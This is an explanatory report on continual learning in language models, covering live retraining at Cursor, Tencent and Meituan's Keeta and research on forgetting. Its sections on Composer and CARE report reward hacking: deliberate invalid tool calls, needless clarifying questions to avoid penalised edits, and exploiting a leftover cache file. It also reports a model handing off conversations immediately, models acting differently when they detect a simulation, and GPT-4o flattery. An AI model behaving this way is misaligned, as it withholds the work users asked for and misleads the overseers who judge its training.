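Some researchers think that assistants will stay badly limited until they can learn by updating their weights after deployment, which is usually called continual learning. In June 2025, Transformer reports, Patel called the lack of this ability a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. In August 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the problem might be "not as difficult as it seems". Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, went further and argued that scaling up current systems would be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

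In a 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Patel presents the case against his own position. Training is very inefficient, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. New employees often need six months to become useful, so if the context window could hold six months of experience, a model could learn the job there without any change to its weights.

Patel replies that an ever-growing store of text does not scale. People compress what they learn, and he thinks this helps them apply it to new situations. The size of current context windows supports his view for now. Spread over six months, or about 125 working days, a million-token window has room for 8,000 tokens a day. By the end of its training, the bug-fixing model described earlier was using about 33,000 tokens per attempt, so the window would hold about 30 full attempts. A six-month record would have to be mostly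 summaries, and whoever writes them has to decide what will matter later.

Patel also argues that serving users is wasteful, because he estimates that it takes 30 to 50 percent of an AI company's compute and does nothing to improve the model. This is an overstatement, since all three companies can train later models on chats that users have allowed them to use. But it is nearly true of the data Patel cares about most, the knowledge a model picks up inside organisations, because OpenAI leaves business workspaces out of training by default. Better learning methods alone would not change that, because organisations would also have to agree to share what the model learns about them or pay for a separate model of their own.

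The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes Patel's analogy about learning the saxophone. A student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes notes on what went wrong and gives them to the next student, who has never played either. No amount of notes would produce a good player. Mowshowitz accepts that notes and adapters will not bring radical changes, but he thinks they can handle the kind of preference learning that Patel finds missing, and that developers can retrain the whole model from time to time.

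The analogy fits best when the model lacks the skill. For many office tasks, a current model is more like an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who could do quite well with written notes about the songs and the other players. If so, notes should work well for teaching a model facts and preferences, but much less well for teaching it new skills.

### Notes and weight updates compared

Harrington and colleagues tested eight ways of learning in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), using Qwen3-8B for all but one part of the study. The experiment with three unrelated fields, described earlier, favoured weight updates that keep the model close to its previous version. The other experiments gave less clear results.

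One experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia. In each of three rounds, the methods received 500 changed facts. The researchers then tested them on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones, to see whether learning the new facts damaged knowledge of the old. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best, reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 in the last round, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, a form of self-distillation in which the model's previous version acts as the teacher, had a larger drop on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on changed facts by an average of 1.6 points without this trade-off.

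Much of the damage came from the test. Many of the Wikipedia edits changed only format or wording, so they contained no new fact. When Harrington and colleagues removed those edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. (SDPO here learns from pairs of better and worse answers, unlike the method of the same name that uses error messages.) With 50 test facts, a gain of 0.05 amounts to two or three facts, so there is little evidence so far that reinforcement learning is best at updating knowledge.

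In another experiment, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall in the next 30 days. It trained on the reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. GRPO got worse, probably because share prices are so noisy that it often rewarded bad reasoning. SDFT's accuracy on later years climbed to about 62 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned a lasting pattern. But by then only one later year was left, with 50 test reports, so 62 percent means 31 correct predictions, and guessing would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time. On the years it had already trained on, SDFT stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

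The clearest success for written notes came from agents working in a copy of Gmail. Each task was a chain of dependent steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A method called ACE kept a playbook of advice drawn from past attempts and edited it one entry at a time, which helps prevent the loss of useful details that can occur when the whole playbook is rewritten. The playbook raised Qwen-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent without changing the model's weights. It helped at every chain length, but almost all attempts at ten-step chains failed with or without it.

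The smaller Qwen-8B could not complete any chain longer than one step. After fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40 percent of the three-step chains and 6.7 percent of the ten-step ones. This fits the idea that models need training to gain skills they lack. But the results don't allow a fair comparison between keeping notes and updating weights, because the two methods ran on different models and the smaller model learned from the stronger agent instead of its own use.

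Each training stage took at most an hour on eight H100 chips, or about $28 at the price advertised in October. For a small model, cost would rarely be a good reason to prefer notes over updating the model.

Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, presents a benchmark that separates learning from initial ability. Each system works through a series of related tasks twice, once keeping its experience and once starting fresh every time. The gain on task t is

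g<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub>(with experience) − r<sub>t</sub>(without experience)

where r is the reward. In one series, an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database and should need fewer exploratory searches as it learns the layout. Then some columns disappear and others get new names, and the agent has to drop the outdated part of what it knows.

The simplest method, leaving past experience in the context, earned the highest total reward across six such areas. More elaborate memory systems cost more and did worse. For example, a system with a notepad wrongly treated a set of medical study definitions as belonging to a different study. The task series were of medium length, so they may not have filled the context enough to cause problems, and the first release did not test any method that changes the weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that, for a 9-billion-parameter model,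 including past attempts in the prompt helped far more than retraining.

The experiments so far favour Lambert's side for related tasks that fit in the context. They provide much less evidence about Patel's main concern, months of work in one organisation, because none of them lasts nearly that long.

Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of December, that has not happened in the sense Patel means, since the main assistants still rely on notes between releases. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), an August survey, uses a broader definition that also counts improvements in memory systems, prompts and libraries of saved skills. There has been real progress by that definition, and Douglas could claim to be partly right, though the result is hard to call satisfying when an assistant recommends a steakhouse a week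 after the user's correction.

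## Products that retrain on their users within hours

Cursor, unlike the makers of the main assistants, has retrained models in its live products several times a day, based on what users did with the models' output. It first did this with Tab, which completes code as a programmer types, and later with its coding agent, Composer. Nearly all the published results come from Cursor, which sells both products.

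### Tab and the two-hour cycle

Whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts their next change to the code, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours, so about 25 to 33 million requests arrived during each cycle.

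Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the existing code doesn't indicate what the programmer will do next. Either the model has to learn when to suggest nothing, or a separate filter has to hide some of its suggestions. In 2022, GitHub Copilot had a filter that scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15 percent.

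Cursor trained Tab itself instead, using a policy gradient. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. To set the threshold at another value k, a developer would set the reward to 1 − k for acceptance and −k for rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether Tab could go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

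Jain reports that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. If they had previously accepted 30 out of every 100, the new model would show 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept 30 and reject 49, down from 70 rejections. Live training mostly removed unwanted suggestions, which is a useful but narrower improvement than writing better code. Cursor hasn't said how many updates this took.

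### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for editing files and running commands over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor retrains it on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, including their responses to its work. It turns these responses into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. Cursor then checks the new version for regressions, partly with its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if it passes. The process takes about five hours, which allows almost five versions a day.

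The main reason to train on live use is that engineers can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than they can simulate the programmer. Cursor's Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can also sometimes detect that an environment is simulated, and then try tricks that it wouldn't use in production.

But Cassano also called live training "pretty inefficient". Cursor keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, so its GPUs are idle for long periods while it waits for users to respond to the newest version. Each request also produces only one rollout, whereas GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task. A single attempt can fail because the model made a mistake or because the request was very hard. Averaging over many requests reduces this noise, which is probably part of why Cursor needs such large batches.

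Users also suffer from any bad version, so Cursor can't experiment as freely as it could in a simulation. The model has to be good before live training starts, because a bad one would get no users and therefore no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks described live training as the cherry on top of the earlier training.

Cursor ran an A/B test of live training on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions of the model during the same period. Edits by the live-trained model remained in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3 percent.

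Cursor didn't publish the number of users, the margins of error, the cost or the starting levels, so it isn't certain that the percentages are relative changes. It also didn't publish the number of cycles, which is the most important missing figure for judging speed. If the 2.28 percent gain took 10 cycles, or about two days, each cycle added roughly 0.23 percent. If it took 200 cycles, or six weeks, each added about 0.01 percent. The test suggests that live training can improve a model that is already good, but it provides almost no evidence of how fast.

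### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward.

Training encouraged broken calls even though they never appeared in the training data, probably because valid attempts at hard tasks usually failed and each update made those attempts less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, outputs that escaped the penalty became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by including the broken calls as negative examples.

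The other hack was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

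A made-up reward shows how this works. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question earns 0. An edit with chance p of being kept then has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the model does better by asking a question whenever p is below 0.5. If every question costs 0.4, editing is better whenever

2p − 1 > −0.4

which means that p only has to exceed 0.3. Cursor hasn't published its actual correction.

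Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But a Composer user has asked for work and loses time answering a needless question. The hack could also have distorted the A/B test. Users will keep a larger share of a model's edits if it attempts only safe ones, so the 2.28 percent gain would be stronger evidence of improvement if Cursor had also published how often each version made edits.

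Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to detect. A model can exploit any part of the system, from data collection to the reward formula. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users notice that their work isn't getting done, so each hack helps developers find a flaw in the system.

This is true of hacks that annoy people, but many ChatGPT users rated GPT-4o's flattery highly, so their feedback didn't protect them from it. Cursor caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and engineers can only monitor behaviours they think to measure.

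### Cursor's later models

Cursor's announcements of newer models contain no further results from live training. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits the model's progress to larger-scale training on simulated tasks, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Cursor also used a form of self-distillation to target specific mistakes. For example, if the model called a tool that didn't exist, the teacher's context at that point included a list of the available tools.

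The synthetic tasks led to new reward hacks. In some tasks, Composer had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case, it used a leftover cache file to work out the deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). Cursor found these hacks with monitoring agents.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents and cost much less per task than the leaders. Outside tests like this can't measure how much of the model's ability came from live training, because nobody outside Cursor has a version trained without it.

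Cursor now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In July the two released Grok 4.5, trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents (Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*). User data therefore still shapes the weights, but more slowly, because it does so through training a new model. Reinforcement learning for Grok 4.5's successor, Grok 4.7, focused on problems that take many hours (Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*).

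Long tasks also make live feedback stale. In March, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works for eight hours before anyone looks at the result would get no feedback until after a five-hour cycle had ended. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work. Cassano said Cursor was shortening the cycle to make training more stable, but would eventually have to lengthen it for longer tasks.

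### Why the number of users matters

Small improvements are hard to tell apart from chance. Suppose users keep 80 percent of a model's edits and a new version raises this by 2.28 percent, to about 81.8 percent. A common rule of thumb for the number of edits needed in each group of an A/B test is

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the starting rate and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Here,

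n ≈ 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01824² ≈ 7,700

The test therefore needs about 15,400 edits in total. The table shows how long collecting them would take at three assumed levels of use.

| Source of edits | Edits per day | Time to collect 15,400 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 100 | 154 working days |
| A firm with 100 developers | 10,000 | about 1.5 working days |
| A large product | 1 million | about 22 minutes |

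These times are underestimates, because edits in the same session tend to succeed or fail together, and the developer also has to wait to see which edits users keep. But they still show how large the difference is. One developer would need about seven months to test a single improvement, and by then the underlying model would probably be out of date.

Even a company with a large product can't easily measure the benefit of every update. If the 2.28 percent gain had built up evenly over ten cycles, each cycle's share would be a tenth as large and would take 100 times as many edits to detect. At a million edits a day, confirming the benefit of one five-hour update would take a day and a half of traffic. A quick check before deployment can catch serious damage, but at this pace the company has to trust that most updates help and test their combined effect later.

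A model can learn from fewer examples than it takes to prove that it has learned, but it still needs many when each one is only a noisy sign of approval or disapproval. Cursor uses billions of tokens per cycle. One developer generating 10 million tokens a day would need 100 working days to produce one billion.

Cursor's method is therefore impractical for adapting a model to one person. A firm with hundreds of developers might manage an update every day or two. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but each firm would need enough traffic of its own, since pooling data from many firms would produce a general model again.

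Many of the things a firm wants a model to learn come up only once. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) points out that a model for summarising documents gets feedback on thousands of them, while an employee may be told something once and have to follow it from then on. Baseten sells infrastructure for running specialised models, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty of teaching general ones, but the contrast is fair. A single instruction is better placed in the model's context than learned through retraining. Researchers are also looking for ways to learn from less data. *CLaaS* (2026), for example, describes a service that stores rollouts from live use and trains on them in the background.

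### Learning more from each interaction

A rejected suggestion shows that something was wrong, but not what the user wanted instead. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy gets more information from a rejection by learning from the code the user eventually writes.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CodeBuddy, a coding assistant, is trained on its users' code. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the software records the code just before and after the cursor. It tracks what appears between those two pieces of code until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, and then saves the result. A larger model cuts this down to the part that would have made a good suggestion at the time. After checks for errors and private information, CodeBuddy's model is fine-tuned to produce that code.

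Over five months, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Among outside users it was 37.6 percent with the new model and 25.0 percent with the old one. The main training set had only 50,000 examples. CodeBuddy has more than 10,000 daily users, who make an average of 273 requests each. At that rate it receives 50,000 requests in under half an hour, although many of them would be filtered out.

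The share of code written by the assistant rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. As with Tab, a good part of the gain probably came from making fewer or shorter suggestions. The training data included cases where the right output was no suggestion. Dong and colleagues also kept improving how they extracted and selected the examples, so the five-month rise doesn't measure the effect of repeated retraining alone. And the code a user keeps may be a quick workaround, which the model would learn to imitate.

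Customer service has much less data, and customers can't correct the model's reply by rewriting it. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a 31-billion-weight model that handles complaints in seven regions for Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. They first trained it on past conversations handled by GPT-5.4, which it was meant to replace. Between July 30 and October 15, 2026, they updated it five times based on its failures. Each version served customers for about one to two weeks, so this loop is far slower than Cursor's.

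An outside frontier model reviews the conversations and decides whether each failure came from the Keeta model or from something else, such as a broken tool. If the Keeta model was at fault, the outside model finds the first wrong decision and writes a minimal correction, which a separate check has to approve. The Keeta model then attempts that decision again and learns from the attempt by self-distillation, with the diagnosis and the correction in the teacher's context. Customer ratings would be a poor reward here because most customers don't leave one, and those who do may be angry about a late courier or cold food.

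The last update used only 280 corrections, which suggests that a firm can improve a model with little data if each example explains what went wrong. The training method also mattered. Conventional fine-tuning on the same corrections made the model call tools without stopping. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the corrected answer over the original one, made it hand conversations to a human in the first turn. The DPO model passed only 15.1 percent of simulated cases, but reviewers found errors in just 1.88 percent of its conversations because it did so little that could go wrong. Like Composer when it asked questions, it scored well on one measure by avoiding the work.

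With self-distillation, the confirmed error rate on 559 simulated cases fell from 6.42 percent before the first update to 1.97 percent after the fifth, compared with 4.60 percent for GPT-5.4. The 1.97 percent figure is probably a little optimistic, because Jiang and colleagues chose the last version from four variants tested on the same cases. GPT-5.4 still passed more cases, 96.8 percent to the new model's 94.1 percent. When the new model completely replaced GPT-5.4, the cost of handling an order fell by about 70 percent, but that saving came from using a smaller in-house model, not from repeated retraining.

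Real customers were initially less satisfied with the new model than with GPT-5.4, by 4.6 percentage points. The gap grew to 8.0 points after the first update, but after the fifth the new model was 1.7 points ahead. With so few ratings, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points behind to 6 points ahead, and Jiang and colleagues rightly claim only that the two models are level. Reliably detecting a 1.7-point lead would take about 15 times as many ratings. Collecting them at the rate of the final test would mean keeping one version in service for about five months.

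## Keeping old abilities through repeated updates

Keeta's model went through five updates in eleven weeks, and Composer can go through almost five in a day. Each update trains the model on recent examples, which cover only a small part of what it can do. If each update slightly weakens the model's other abilities, more frequent updates will weaken them faster.

### Why new training damages old abilities

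A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, and an update moves each weight in whichever direction reduces the loss on the current batch. If the batch has no examples of old tasks, the gradient contains no information about them.

A toy model with two weights shows the problem. Its output is

a x<sub>1</sub> + b x<sub>2</sub>

In the old task, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, which the model gets with a = 1 and b = 1. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. The error on the new task is (a − 3)<sup>2</sup>, so the gradient is 2(a − 3) for a and zero for b. Training raises a to 3 and doesn't change b. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one is 4.

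The model could have solved both tasks with a = 3 and b = −1, but only the old task's error depends on b, so training on the new task alone left b unchanged. Training to reduce the combined error, (a − 3)<sup>2</sup> + (a + b − 2)<sup>2</sup>, finds the solution to both. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. Fine-tuning on new examples alone drives the share of the old behaviour to zero, even though the model can represent both.

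### Replay

Replay mixes old data into each update so that the model keeps training on old tasks. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested it in *TiC-LM* on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it with about 2.9 billion tokens for each later month. In the main replay runs, half of the tokens in each update came from the new month and half from all the earlier months. Giving every month an equal share worked less well, because by the end the newest month made up less than 1 percent of the training data.

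The alternative was to train a new model from scratch about every two years. The seven models this required used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times the 440 billion used by the model that was updated monthly.

The table shows the gap in prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) between each approach and a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. Lower is better, and a gap of 0.01 means about 1 percent higher perplexity. The last column shows the average score on 22 general tests, where higher is better.

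| Method | Older months | Current month | NumPy manual | PyTorch manual | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, no replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.070 | −0.002 | 49.6 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 50.1 |
| Half replay, falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 49.3 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.057 | 50.6 |

Replay removed most of the forgetting. Also lowering the learning rate from month to month removed the rest, and the model still did better on current pages than periodically retrained models, because those can be up to two years out of date. Penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier months, without replay, only cut the gap on older months to 0.055.

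The continually updated models did worse than the retrained ones on the general tests and on the manual for NumPy, a long-established programming library. Replay made the model worse at PyTorch, a library released in 2016, and at programming questions from Stack Overflow. Pages from 2013 contain nothing about PyTorch, so training on them again wastes part of the training budget. The right amount of replay therefore depends on how fast a subject changes, and one model has to cover many subjects.

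The 2.6-fold saving also depends on the developer needing a reasonably current model throughout the eleven years. The last of the seven retrained models took 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run, so a developer who needed just one model, in July 2024, would have done better to train it from scratch.

Replay also requires the old data. A company that trains on users' chats may have to delete them after a fixed period, and a developer who starts from someone else's open-weight model usually doesn't have the original training data.

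### Adapters

An adapter avoids changing the original weights at all. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the model uses

W + BA

in place of a weight matrix W. Training changes only B and A, which are long and thin. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many.

Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is active, the combined model can forget old abilities in much the same way as a fully retrained one. The adapter's small number of weights also limits how much the model can learn, as Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*.

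A developer who updates a model many times can keep training the same adapter, but it may lose what it learned in earlier updates. Training a new adapter for each update avoids this loss, but after 100 updates, a program has to choose the right one of 100 adapters for each request. Some requests will need what two adapters learned, and there are 4,950 possible pairs to test.

### Updating only a few weights

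Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues wanted the large capacity of full training without its interference. They replaced one ordinary layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers. The model reads only a few slots for each token, so it can store different facts in different slots.

Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing those would do widespread damage. The training program therefore gives each slot a score:

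score = (c / C) × log(1,001 / (b + 1))

Here c is how often the current batch reads the slot, C is the batch's total number of reads, and b is how many of 1,000 batches of general text also read the slot. If all 1,000 read it, the logarithm is zero and the slot is not updated. If only nine do, the logarithm is 4.6. The program then updates the 500 slots with the highest scores, about 0.05 percent of the memory.

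The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse updates. With sparse updates, the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. Updating every slot that a batch read, instead of only selected ones, caused much more forgetting. Sparse updates also did better across a range of learning rates and adapter sizes, so the result doesn't depend on one badly chosen setting for the other methods.

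Most existing models don't have a memory layer, but developers can add one. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues added one to a model with half a billion parameters. Its score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 points, and two measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of their original values. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the score more but clearly worsened both measures of forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports little forgetting with added memory layers, but severe damage to mathematical reasoning from full fine-tuning.

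These models are all small, and most of the tests involve learning facts, which a system could also look up in a database. Sparse updates would be more valuable if they worked for skills such as coding, where lookup helps less, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers that usually come from another source. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

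The best predictor of forgetting was how far the new model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's:

E<sub>x from the new task</sub>[ KL( π<sub>0</sub>(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where π<sub>0</sub> is the original model and π the new one. In a small image-recognition experiment, this distance explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, the distance explained 71 percent.

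The image experiment also suggests why reinforcement learning stays closer. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and for an even digit any even answer counted as correct. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit with probability 0.3. Reinforcement learning rewards the even answers it already gives, so their probabilities grow in proportion, to about 0.86 and 0.14. The KL divergence of this result from the original is log(1/0.7), or 0.36. If a fine-tuning example instead gives "2" as the only answer, the model has to move by log(1/0.1), or 2.3, to be just as correct. (This measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, which predicted forgetting nearly as well.)

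Fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers used the correct answers closest to the original network's own. Training only on correct answers the network had just generated, without penalising wrong ones, protected old abilities about as well as GRPO. This suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of where its answers come from, rather than because of anything else in the method.

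Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's explicit penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most of their tests. Fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers still caused forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it. This suggests that rollouts can be somewhat stale and still protect old abilities, which would help fast training systems.

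In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued that much of the forgetting blamed on fine-tuning comes from the training settings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its old abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the 1.03-point loss is one question. They also repeated the experiment from *Retaining by Doing* in which fine-tuning had caused the most forgetting. With different settings, fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and caused almost no forgetting.

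Even with carefully chosen settings, fine-tuning sometimes gained less than self-distillation, which trains on the model's own outputs. When Joshi and colleagues trained the model on US bar exam questions and allowed it to lose at most 3 points on old abilities, fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which matters in a loop that updates the model several times a day, because nobody can search for the best settings before every update.

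Reinforcement learning can still cause serious forgetting when tasks differ enough. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model that processes images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table shows the model's average accuracy on each task right after it learned that task and again after it had learned all five.

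| Method | Right after each task | After all five | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO, the new method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

GRPO lost about half as much as fine-tuning, but the loss was still large. On navigation, the model ended up scoring lower than it had before any training. To explain this, the researchers argue that distance measured on the new task is a poor guide to changes on old tasks unless the tasks are similar. They prove that a small distance measured on the old task guarantees a small loss there, but measuring it requires data from that task.

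CPO gets around this by recording which weights moved most while the model learned each task and penalising later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped. The method needs no old data and almost no extra computing, but the list of protected weights grows with each task. The test covered only five tasks, too few to show whether enough weights would remain free to change after hundreds of updates.

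Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, give a different reason to doubt that distance explains forgetting. In their experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the version trained with reinforcement learning moved further from the original than the fine-tuned version did, as measured on tests of old abilities, yet it kept more of those abilities. It also kept more of the original's attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) in use. The comparison isn't clean, because they applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model rather than to the original. Still, the result suggests that distance is more useful as a warning sign of forgetting than as a full explanation.

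The order of training may matter too. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and suggests that fine-tuning a model after reinforcement learning can overwrite what it learned. A loop that alternates between the two could repeatedly lose the gains from reinforcement learning.

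### Parts that learn at different speeds

In an ordinary language model, the context changes with every token, while the weights stay the same after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a project at Google, introduces a design called Hope, which has a series of blocks that update at different intervals between these extremes. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned, and the model can recover some of it from the slower blocks, which keep knowledge longer.

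The researchers converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to this design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn new categories of text, such as 77 types of question from bank customers, while still recognising the earlier ones. Hope was more accurate than an ordinary Llama model that had the same extra training and was given examples in its context. It was also more accurate than a method that penalises changes to important weights. But sorting short texts is much easier than keeping a broad set of skills through months of updates.

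Hope did worse when it replaced ordinary attention entirely. In one test, models had to find a long identification code in 16,000 tokens of text. Hope succeeded 24.8 percent of the time, while a Transformer, the usual design for language models, succeeded 40.8 percent of the time. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention reached 42.4 percent, so the different speeds didn't hurt performance on this test but improved it only slightly.

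### Losing the ability to learn

After many updates, a neural network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A model with this problem might keep all its old skills and still improve less with every cycle.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found plasticity loss in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. The loss appeared earlier in the smaller models. It also occurred when the mix of languages in the training data stayed constant, so changes in task can't be the only cause.

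The largest of these models is thousands of times smaller than a model with a trillion weights. The trend with size is encouraging, but even if the problem appears later in larger models, it could still appear in a loop that runs for years. *TiC-LM* provides some indirect evidence from a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, which was still learning new web pages well after 113 monthly updates. However, when Li and colleagues trained the first month's model on all the later months at once, it scored 49.9 on the general tests, compared with 50.6 for a model trained from scratch. The early training may have left it slightly less able to learn, but the difference is small and the two models also saw different mixes of data.

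A more direct test would be to train an early checkpoint and a recent one on the same unfamiliar task and compare how much each improves. This would require one extra short training run, and only occasionally.

### What retesting adds to a cycle

None of these methods guarantees that an update has done no harm, so the developer still has to test each new version. In the hypothetical 20-minute loop from the first section, the check took 4 minutes. If it took two hours, each cycle would last 136 minutes, allowing about 10 updates a day instead of 72. Running the checks in parallel with the other stages could restore the original pace of a new version every 20 minutes, but six versions would be in testing at any moment, and each would still wait two hours before reaching users.

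Small losses take many questions to detect. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, detecting a drop from 80 to 78 percent takes

n ≈ 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02<sup>2</sup> = 6,400

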